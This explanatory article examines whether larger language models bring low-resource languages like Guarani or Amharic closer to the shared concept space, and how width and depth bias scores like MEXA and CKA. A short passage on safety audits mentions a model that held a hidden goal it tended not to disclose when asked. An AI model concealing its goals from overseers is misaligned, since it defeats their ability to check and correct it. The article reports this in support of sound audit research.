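# Does model scale close the cross-lingual alignment gap for low-resource languages?

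## What does it mean for a language to be inside or outside a model's shared concept space?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with one set of weights. Most such models are trained mainly on English, with only tiny amounts of text in many other languages, but much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. The usual explanation is a shared concept space, a part of the model's internal representations that encodes meaning in much the same way whatever the input language and is strongest in the middle layers. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal components for smallness and opposites became active and triggered a component for largeness, which later steps turned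 into a word in the language of the question.

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which words or sentences with the same meaning have similar internal representations in different languages. ("Alignment" here does not refer to an AI system's agreement with human values.) Languages with little training text tend to have lower cross-lingual alignment, and people loosely describe them as partly outside the shared space.

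### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. It usually splits text in languages that are rare in the training data into smaller pieces. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens for the same set of sentences in several languages. With the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model, the average sentence took 26 tokens in English, 41 in Indonesian and 55 in Guarani, a language of Paraguay.

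The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. These computations depend on the model's parameters, which are weights learned in training. A model's scale is its number of parameters. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers each, so a 26-token sentence produces 416 activations. To compare whole sentences, researchers usually average each sentence's activations across its tokens at one layer.

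The comparison also needs parallel sentences, meaning translations of the same sentence into several languages. Most studies take them from FLORES-200, a dataset from Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind (NLLB) that covers about 200 languages. The FLORES-200 development set has 997 sentences.

### The course of a sentence through the layers

In the standard account, as described in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), the bottom layers map the input language into an intermediate shared space, the middle layers process the content there, and the top layers map the result to the output language. In the model studied in that paper, these three stages cover layers 0 to 9, 10 to 15 and 16 to 23.

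Studies using quite different methods find this pattern. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that, in models of Finnish and English, the similarity of translation pairs rises quickly between layers 4 and 6, stays high through the middle layers and falls sharply after layer 22. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traces the computation in Llama 3.2 1B on tasks such as naming antonyms and translating "flower" into French or Arabic. It finds language-specific components in the early and final layers and language-neutral ones in the middle.

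The evidence seems stronger for the last stage than for the first. Some of it comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that break activations down into features, which are directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were language-specific, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were in the early to middle layers, so there was little sign of a distinct language-specific first stage. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) also found that language-specific information in Llama 3.1 8B was mostly in the second half of the network.

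Martins and Dunn (2026) pose a sharper challenge to the idea that a model's middle layers discard the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, they conclude that these features are represented throughout the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to detect which of 200 languages a sentence was in. If the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B had discarded the input language, the probe should have failed there. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. In a second test on parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences, almost every sentence was closer to the average of its own language than to the averages of the other two, including in the middle layer.

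This is less damaging to the idea of a shared space than it looks. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation of a sentence $x$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of three parts:

$$h_\ell(x) \approx m(x) + c_\ell + e_\ell(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ depends only on the meaning, $c_\ell$ is the same for every sentence of the language, and $e_\ell(x)$ is the remainder. A probe for language identity can succeed using $c_\ell$ alone. Suppose we rank a thousand Spanish sentences by the dot product of their activations with those of one English sentence. The Spanish constant adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the order, but the remainder can spoil it. A language is therefore inside the shared space to the extent that the meaning part outweighs the remainder, even if every layer carries a clear language label. Martins and Dunn themselves allow that language-neutral conceptual information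 may exist alongside the label.

Martins and Dunn summarise a separate dispute over whether the shared space is neutral between languages. Some researchers hold that models in effect translate the input into English and reason in English. Others think the space consists of abstract concepts with a bias towards the dominant training language. A version of Llama adapted to Chinese appears to use Chinese in place of English, which suggests that the bias follows the training data. On either view, a language the model has barely encountered is furthest from the shared space.

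### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data. The developers of many models, including Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, have not released that data, so researchers use proxies for the amount of text in each language.

The crudest measure is a language's share of the web. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) counts a language as low-resource if it accounts for less than 0.1% of online content, though it acknowledges that there is no universal cutoff. By this definition Hindi is low-resource, with 350 million native speakers but only 0.04% of websites.

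Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted the world's languages into six classes by number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of raw text, and number of entries in two catalogues of labelled datasets. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no data of either kind. Class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) lists Hindi in class 4 of this scheme.

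*No Language Left Behind* (NLLB, 2022) classifies languages by the data available for translation. It defines a language as low-resource if fewer than a million distinct translated sentence pairs are publicly available for it. By this definition, 150 languages are low-resource, while Hindi is high-resource. Many alignment studies use this two-way split because it comes with FLORES-200.

| Language | Joshi class (0 to 5) | NLLB tier |
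|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4 | High |
| Afrikaans | 3 | High |
| Cebuano | 3 | Low |
| Maltese | 2 | High |
| Swahili | 2 | High |
| Irish | 2 | Low |
| Amharic | 2 | Low |

The schemes disagree because they count different things, and a language can have a modest Wikipedia but a good deal of translated text. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of how papers use the label, found that even papers that define it by data differ over which kind of data has to be missing. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes revising the Joshi classes by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This measure is probably closer to what a language model trains on, but it is still a proxy. A result about "low-resource languages" in one study may therefore concern languages that another study classifies as high-resource.

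### The gap at about 8 billion parameters

The most direct test of alignment is retrieval, which compares the representation of a sentence in one language with those of all the candidates in another and counts how often the translation ranks highest. (The alignment score MEXA applies the same idea to English and one other language.) Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran this test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in all 1,190 directions between 35 languages. They used the 997 FLORES-200 sentences and averaged activations over tokens. They divided the cosine similarity between two sentences by the average cosine similarity of each to its nearest neighbours, so that a sentence close to everything gains no advantage.

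A random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. Average accuracy was far higher but still below 50%. It was best in the middle layers, and Llama did better than Qwen. Low-resource languages, as classified by the NLLB tiers, scored less than half the overall average, or under 25%, and many scored zero in Qwen. Tokenization may explain part of this, because averaging over fragments that don't match units of meaning summarizes a sentence poorly. Liu and Niehues trained the models for better alignment and give the same explanation for the smaller gains in languages with non-Latin scripts.

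Those averages include pairs such as Khmer and Amharic, where the model is weak in both languages. When one of the languages is English, scores are much higher, but the gap is still wide. *From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and counted a sentence as aligned only if retrieval succeeded in both directions. On FLORES-200, 83.8% of sentences in the better-resourced "head" languages met this test, compared with 41.0% in the "long-tail" languages. On Tatoeba, a collection with less varied sentences, the figures were 16.9% and 10.1%. Head languages therefore scored higher on both test sets, but the gap was 42.8 points on FLORES-200 and 6.8 points on Tatoeba.

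Huang and colleagues also scored individual pairs by comparing which neurons were on or off. Italian and French scored 0.84, while Italian and Uighur scored 0.18. Kazakh and Tatar, two Turkic languages that the study treats as low-resource, scored 0.53, while Gujarati and Banjar, which are unrelated, scored 0.22. Kinship between languages seems to matter a good deal, and so does how the study labels them. Its low-resource pairs include Hungarian with Yiddish, although Hungarian is in Joshi class 4 and NLLB's high tier.

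Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, looked at this more systematically in 31 languages, 18 of them high-resource and 13 low-resource by the NLLB tiers. Their models were Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each position $i$ in the activation vector they took its values over many sentences in language $\ell$ and over the translations in $\ell'$, computed the correlation between the two series, and averaged over all $d$ positions:

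$$\mathrm{ANC}(\ell,\ell') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{corr}\big(f^i_\ell(x),\, f^i_{\ell'}(x')\big)$$

Adding a constant to a series doesn't change its correlation with another series, so this measure also can't detect a fixed language label. Pairs of high-resource languages correlated strongly, and pairs that included a low-resource language correlated less strongly. When Wilie and colleagues projected the activations of Aya Expanse onto a plane, languages formed separate clusters in the first and last layers. In the middle layer, many languages overlapped across families, such as English and Russian with Indonesian, while others stayed separate. The researchers describe this as a shared core with fragmented regions around it. The extent of the core depends on the model. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, all the mean correlations exceeded 0.5, but in Aya Expanse, only the means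 for high-resource pairs and for pairs from the same region did.

The effect of resources is hard to separate from how closely the languages in this sample are related. Of the 18 high-resource languages, 14 are Indo-European, compared with 4 of the 13 low-resource ones, and Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may explain some of the stronger correlations. The best-correlated pair in Llama 3.1 8B is Mandarin with Yue Chinese, a low-resource language. A language with little text can apparently be well inside the shared space if it has a close, high-resource relative there.

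Newer models still have the problem, although one common measure suggests otherwise. Sakajo and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations was close to 0.9 for every language they tried. These included Guarani and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, both of which Qwen3 8B can hardly translate. Its output scored 5.4 for Guarani and 3.6 for Jinghpaw on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 36.1 for Indonesian. A high cosine similarity may only mean that all the model's representations lie in one small region, a possibility that *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* also raises.

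Sakajo and colleagues linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree based on the distances between their activations, then counted the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. On this measure, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were close to English, while the low-resource languages formed a cluster farther away. But part of the distance comes from the tokenizer alone, because a tree of 26 tokens needs at least 29 insertions to match one of 55.

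### The question of scale

All these figures describe models of roughly one size. Write $A_{\text{high}}(N)$ and $A_{\text{low}}(N)$ for the average alignment scores of high-resource and low-resource languages in a model with $N$ parameters. The alignment gap is $A_{\text{high}}(N) - A_{\text{low}}(N)$. As $N$ grows, low-resource languages might enter the shared space, in which case $A_{\text{low}}$ catches up and the gap closes. They might move toward it while both scores rise equally, leaving the gap unchanged. Or they might stay outside, with $A_{\text{low}}$ hardly changing. We cannot always distinguish these cases from the gap alone, because scores have a ceiling. Once high-resource languages are near it, even a small gain by low-resource languages narrows the gap.

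The evidence on whether scale closes the gap is mixed. Anthropic found that larger models share more features between languages, but its published comparison covers only English, French and Chinese, which are all high-resource languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports that shared concept spaces form early in training and then remain fairly stable, and that how well a language aligns with them depends on its similarity to other languages and on the composition of the training data. If no other factors matter, a larger model trained on the same text should align a low-resource language such as Guarani little better than a smaller one.

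The answer matters for safety audits that examine a model's activations or features as well as its outputs. In one such audit, Anthropic found features for a hidden goal that a model had tended not to disclose when asked directly. An auditor who trains a probe for harmful intent on English text, or labels SAE features from English examples, and then uses them on Amharic assumes that the same meaning produces similar activations in both languages. The auditor needs to know whether that assumption is safer with a larger model.

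## How is alignment measured, and can scores be compared between models of different sizes?

Whether a larger model brings Guarani or Amharic closer to English depends partly on how we measure closeness. Researchers mainly use four kinds of score, which don't all measure the same property. Each score can change with a model's size even when the relation between the languages stays the same.

### MEXA and the trouble with raw cosine

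The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This average can be high even when alignment is poor, as the Guarani results for Qwen3 8B suggested.

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, avoid this problem by using only the order of the cosines. They take $n$ sentences in some language and their English translations, and fill a table in which $c_{ij}(l)$ is the cosine at layer $l$ between sentence $i$ in that language and sentence $j$ in English. A translation pair counts as aligned if its cosine is the highest in both its row and its column. The score is the share of pairs that pass:

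$$\mu(l)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii}(l)>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij}(l),\,c_{ji}(l)\}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take three sentences with these cosines:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.70 | **0.78** | 0.79 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.65** |

The translation pairs, in bold, have a high average cosine of 0.75, but the unrelated pairs average 0.66. The MEXA score is only 1/3 because sentence 1 is the only one whose translation pair has the highest cosine in both its row and its column. Sentence 2's pair is below the 0.79 in its row and the 0.80 in its column. Sentence 3's pair is the highest in its row but below the same 0.79 in its column. A language could also have a low average and a MEXA score of 1, for example if its translation pairs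 all had cosines of 0.30 and every other cosine was below 0.10.

Kargaran and colleagues compared the two approaches on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, in 116 languages. Across languages, MEXA's correlation with accuracy was 0.93 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.84 in Llama 1 7B, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the average cosine of translation pairs. In both models, that average also correlated above 0.9 with the average cosine of unrelated pairs, so a high raw cosine mostly reflects how close a language's sentences are to English sentences in general.

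The score also depends on how researchers turn a sentence into one vector. In most language models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations of early tokens reflect little of the sentence. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weight each token by its position, so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They also tried using only the last token, which worked well on FLORES-200 but less reliably on Bible verses, perhaps because the models had memorised the verses and the last activation mainly encoded the next word.

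A high MEXA score is very unlikely to arise by chance. In a random table, a pair has the highest value in its row and column with probability $1/(2n-1)$, and with 100 sentences the chance of scoring 0.05 or more is about 0.0002. However, a pair that falls short of the highest value by 0.01 counts the same as one that falls short by 0.5. And because each language is compared only with English, two low-resource languages could resemble each other closely and both score zero.

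### Rotating one language onto another

A model might arrange a language's words in the same pattern as English words, but along different directions in activation space. Translation pairs would then have low cosine similarities, even though a single rotation would align the two patterns. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, look for such a rotation using Procrustes analysis. They use 4,397 nouns in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai.

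Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ are the vectors of $n$ Basque nouns, and the rows of $Y$ are the vectors of their English equivalents. The Procrustes mapping is the rotation (or reflection) $W$ that minimises the total squared distance between the rotated Basque vectors and the English ones:

$$W^{*}=\underset{W^\top W=I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2=UV^\top,\qquad U\Sigma V^\top=X^\top Y$$

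The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$, a standard factorisation that gives the best rotation directly. Peng and Søgaard then rotate each Basque noun and look up the nearest English noun. Like Liu and Niehues, they correct the cosine for vectors that are close to everything, in this case with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(s,t)=2\cos(s,t)-r(s)-r(t)$$

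Here $r(s)$ is the average cosine between $s$ and its nearest neighbours in the other language, usually ten. The score is the share of nouns whose top match is correct. Peng and Søgaard report it without any rotation, with a rotation fitted to 3,000 nouns and tested on the other 1,397, and with a rotation fitted to the test nouns as well. They treat the last score as a ceiling.

Retrieval tests for different properties depending on whether one language's representations are first rotated to match the other's. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "similarity" to mean that sentences have the same neighbours in both languages. They reserve "alignment" for the stronger case in which both languages encode information along the same directions, so that a classifier trained on one works on the other without refitting.

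Alignment scores can depend heavily on whether a rotation is fitted first. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that had each learned from text in only one language. The models share no parameters, and so have no shared concept space. Without a rotation, looking up translations across two models succeeded 0.2% of the time. With a rotation fitted to about 4,000 sentence pairs, it succeeded 88.7% of the time on new sentences. The rotated activations also carried usable content. Inserting the English model's rotated activation for one country into the German model's processing of a sentence about another made the inserted country's capital more likely in 85% of cases.

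Good retrieval after a rotation therefore does not prove that a multilingual model has put two languages into one space. Retrieval without a rotation, including MEXA, tests this better. An auditor could in principle fit a rotation for each language, but this requires parallel sentences, which are scarce for low-resource languages.

### CKA with a shuffled baseline

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations altogether, so there is no map to fit. For $n$ sentences in one language, subtract the average activation and compute the dot product of every sentence with every other. Do the same for their translations. CKA measures how well the two $n\times n$ tables agree. If $X_c$ and $Y_c$ hold the centred activations, one row per sentence, the usual linear version is

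$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F}$$

CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor. In practice, unrelated data also score above 0, so Zhou and colleagues shuffle the sentences of one language, recompute CKA and look at the difference. Shuffling changes only which sentences are paired. At the middle layer, the English model had a CKA of 0.81 with the model for Amharic, one of their low-resource languages, and 0.80 with the Uzbek model. But the shuffled score was 0.41 for Amharic and 0.25 for Uzbek, so less of the Amharic score came from matching meanings.

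CKA can't detect whether two languages use the same directions, because a rotation doesn't change its value. It was 0.71 between the unrotated models, even though retrieval almost always failed. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a few directions with large variance can dominate CKA.

It is unclear how well CKA predicts practical performance. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained three African-language models on tasks in one language and tested them in another, using 12 languages. The rank correlation of CKA with test results averaged 0.10, compared with 0.40 for translation retrieval. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), however, reports that CKA predicted how well worked examples in one language help a model in another, and did so much better than linguistic similarity. That comparison does not show whether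 retrieval would have done better than CKA.

### Overlap of active features

SAE features are easier to interpret than whole activations, so researchers also check whether a sentence and its translation activate the same ones. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, takes the activation of a text's last token at layer $l$ and lists the features with a value above zero. If $F_l(s)$ is that list for text $s$, the Jaccard overlap of two texts is

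$$J_l(s,s')=\frac{|F_l(s)\cap F_l(s')|}{|F_l(s)\cup F_l(s')|}$$

Two texts that each activate 15 features and share 8 of them have a Jaccard overlap of 8/22, or 0.36, although more than half of each text's features are shared. Karne compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs with 16,384 features. The overlap averaged 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. English sentences and their English paraphrases reached only 0.63, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

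The Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly each feature responds. It also covers only the part of an activation that the SAE can reconstruct, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that any analysis of features misses the rest. The missing part may well be larger for low-resource languages. For example, the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* were trained on web text that is mostly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. If Amharic and English have a low overlap in such an SAE, the model may represent them differently, or the SAE may lack features for Amharic. Reporting the reconstruction error for each language would help distinguish these two explanations.

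### What width does to the scores

Larger models usually have activation vectors with more dimensions, which alone makes a linear map easier to fit. With $n$ word pairs and $d$ dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can match any targets exactly, even random ones, if $d$ is at least $n$ and the source vectors are linearly independent. A rotation has less freedom because it must preserve every angle. But in a space with very many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so two unrelated sets of points have nearly the same angles and a rotation can bring them close together.

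This affects Peng and Søgaard's ceiling, which they computed by fitting the rotation to all 4,397 nouns. Llama 2's activations have 4,096 dimensions in the 7B model, 5,120 in the 13B and 8,192 in the 70B, so dimensions outnumber nouns in the two larger models. Overfitting begins well before dimensions outnumber nouns, so a high ceiling is weak evidence at any of these sizes. Retrieval on held-out nouns is much safer, because a map that has only memorised its training pairs fails on new ones. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an unrestricted map came closer to the target vectors than a rotation did, but found fewer translations (81.4% against 88.7%).

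The effect of width on CKA bears directly on the alignment gap. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random datasets. If both have $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples, it reduces to

$$b=\frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

This happens because every sentence has a large dot product with itself. These values fill the diagonals of both tables and match even if no other entries do.

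The same inflation affects related data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves for a simple random model that CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of samples fixed, whatever the true agreement. If $a$ is the CKA that unlimited samples would give and $b$ is the score for unrelated data, the score in that model is approximately $b+(1-b)a$. The table below applies this formula to 997 sentences and the widths of the Llama 3 models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with $a$ set to 0.9 for a high-resource language and 0.3 for a low-resource one at every size.

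| Dimensions | Unrelated data | Low-resource (true score 0.3) | High-resource (true score 0.9) | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The apparent gap shrinks by two thirds although neither language's alignment has changed. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than $d$ directions, so the distortion should be milder, and Zhou and colleagues' shuffled scores were mostly around 0.2. Still, the bias makes the gap appear to close with scale.

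Subtracting the shuffled score doesn't remove the bias, because the difference that remains, $(1-b)a$, also shrinks with width. Gröger and colleagues instead rescale the score by the room left above the baseline:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the observed score and $\tau$ is a level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The formula gives 0.3 and 0.9 in every row of the table if $b$ replaces $\tau$.

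The other remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonals. Murphy and colleagues found that it stays near zero for random matrices with up to 250,000 columns. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the activations or shuffling them raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) confirms that the ordinary estimate keeps a substantial bias if dimensions and samples grow together, so adding sentences in proportion to width does not remove it.

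These corrections can change a conclusion about scale. Gröger and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that, as language models become more capable, their representations of text increasingly resemble vision models' representations of the matching images. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation only fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration may have a different-sized effect when comparing two languages inside one model.

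MEXA should behave more like the nearest-neighbour score, since its chance level depends on the number of sentences and not on width. But greater width can still raise MEXA scores. Suppose that translations have an average cosine of only 0.05 and that the rest of each activation is noise spread evenly over all dimensions. The cosines of unrelated sentences then have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192. With 100 sentences, about a third of the translation pairs would have the highest cosine in their row and column of the similarity matrix in the narrower model, compared with about 95% in the wider one.

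We could reasonably call the wider model's higher score an improvement, because translations are easier to find in that model. But the languages share no larger a part of each activation than they do in the narrower model. Projecting every model's activations onto the same number of dimensions before scoring would show how much of an increase comes from width. Gröger and colleagues found that a measure that starts with such a projection is largely insensitive to width.

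### Depth and dictionaries

MEXA gives each layer a score, so comparing models requires a rule for combining these scores. Suppose a 30-layer model scores 0.7 in its 10 middle layers and 0.1 in the others, for a mean of 0.3. If a 60-layer model has all 30 extra layers in the middle stage, its mean is 0.5, although its highest layer score is still 0.7. If the extra layers lengthen every stage in proportion, the mean stays at 0.3. Doshi and colleagues observed this proportional lengthening, but in small models trained on artificial languages.

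Taking the best layer avoids this problem. In real models, going from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B raises the average MEXA score on FLORES-200 by 0.01 with the mean over layers and by 0.12 with the maximum. The choice also affects the gap between languages within a model. Kargaran and colleagues found that the mean leaves more low-resource languages near zero, which is too low compared with results on an easy reading test, while the maximum scores them too high compared with results on a harder science test.

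Taking the maximum score across layers also introduces a bias, because the highest of 80 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 32. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 32 layers to 80 raises that limit by about 12%, so I don't expect this bias to explain a large increase in the score.

Researchers can remove it by taking the maximum in every shuffled run too, or by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and scoring that layer on another.

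Feature overlap is hard to compare between models for a different reason. Each model needs its own SAE, and the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only these starting values. With 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features were shared across SAEs. If one model has an overlap of 0.4 and another has 0.5, the difference might therefore come more from the SAEs than from the models.

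This instability may be less harmful than it sounds, though perhaps not for low-resource languages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms. Words of a low-resource language are rare surface forms in most SAE training data, so the features that matter for those languages could be among the least stable.

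Comparisons across model sizes should also account for dictionary size. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 14 times as many features as Gemma 3 1B has dimensions, but only 3 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares features across languages and historical periods, keeps this ratio constant by setting the number of features at twice the model's width. A stronger control would be a single dictionary for several models, the idea behind *SharedSAE* (2026). At a minimum, a comparison across sizes should report each model's overlap for unrelated sentences and for paraphrases, and repeat the measurement with several SAEs.

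### Comparing scores across models

Kargaran and colleagues consider MEXA scores comparable between models if the parallel sentences and settings are the same. Using the same sentences matters because a larger pool of candidates contains more near-misses. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the pool from about 1,000 sentences to about 5,000, retrieval after rotation fell from 88.7% to 77.5%.

Even then, the same score may not mean the same thing in practice for two models. Idris and colleagues measured how much higher the average cosine similarity was for translations than for all sentence pairs. Within each of their three models, language pairs with a higher value tended to do better at recognising names of people and places, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.60. When they pooled the models, the correlation became −0.18, because the model with the highest values had the worst results.

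It is better to measure the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages within each model, and then compare the gaps across models. Both scores in each gap then share the same width, depth and dictionary. Subtracting one from the other removes any bias that adds the same amount to both, but not one that compresses the whole scale, as width does with ordinary CKA.

### Three meanings of "closing the gap"

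Even with perfect measurements, two people could disagree about whether a gap has closed. Suppose the scores change as follows:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource score | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Low-resource score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ratio | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Log-odds gap | 3.58 | 3.79 |

The difference between the two scores shrinks slightly and their ratio shrinks a lot, so by either measure the low-resource language is catching up. But the gap widens in log-odds, defined as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$. Although the high-resource language had less room to improve, its failures fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, while the low-resource language's failures fell by less than a quarter, from 90% to 70%.

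Log-odds account for the ceiling at 1, which is useful when high-resource languages score close to it. But they are undefined at 0 and 1, and some low-resource languages score 0. The ratio is also unreliable near zero, because a rise in one score from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the ratio if the other score stays the same. If a study reports both scores, readers can calculate whichever gap they need.

For many purposes the gap matters less than whether the low-resource language has reached a level that suffices for a given use. Kargaran and colleagues offer a way to estimate this for multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing gives 25%, and their idealised line is

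$$\text{accuracy}=0.25+0.75\,\mu\,E$$

where $\mu$ is the MEXA score and $E$ is the model's accuracy in English. If $E$ is 0.9 and a use requires 60% accuracy, the language needs a MEXA score of about 0.52. The low-resource language in the table would reach only about 45% in the larger model, even though its score has tripled. Another language with a score of 0.6 would qualify however far it was behind French. The required level has to come from tests of the use itself, and a level that suffices for answering reading questions may be too low for a safety monitor.

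## Do larger models share more features between widely used languages?

The best evidence that sharing grows with scale comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper describes both the "opposite of small" experiment and a separate count of shared features, but only the count compares models of different sizes.

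### The "opposite of small" circuits

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Haiku reaches its answer. This type of model is a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation between activations, so researchers can link its features into a circuit. The team gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese and kept the features with the most influence on the next word.

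The circuits had the same layout in all three languages. They shared the steps from smallness to largeness, and a separate group of features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the circuit's antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because features taken from English had the same effect in French and Chinese. However, the synonym swap required setting the features to about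 six times their normal activation. The researchers also chose this example from their successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

However, the multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

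### Counting shared features

To count shared features, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They listed every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph, then computed the Jaccard overlap between the lists for each pair of languages at each layer. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

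That result comes from three languages and two models, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the second model only as smaller and less capable. We therefore can't tell how many more parameters Haiku has, or whether it also trained on more French and Chinese text. Differences between the two models' feature dictionaries may also affect the comparison. A dictionary can split one concept into several features, perhaps one for each language, and the count of shared features then misses that concept. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalization they measure as a lower bound, but the amount of splitting could differ between the models.

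In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, a study of English and Japanese, Inaba et al. (2025) also found that larger models have a stronger tendency to form bilingual representations. This tendency is strongest in the middle layers.

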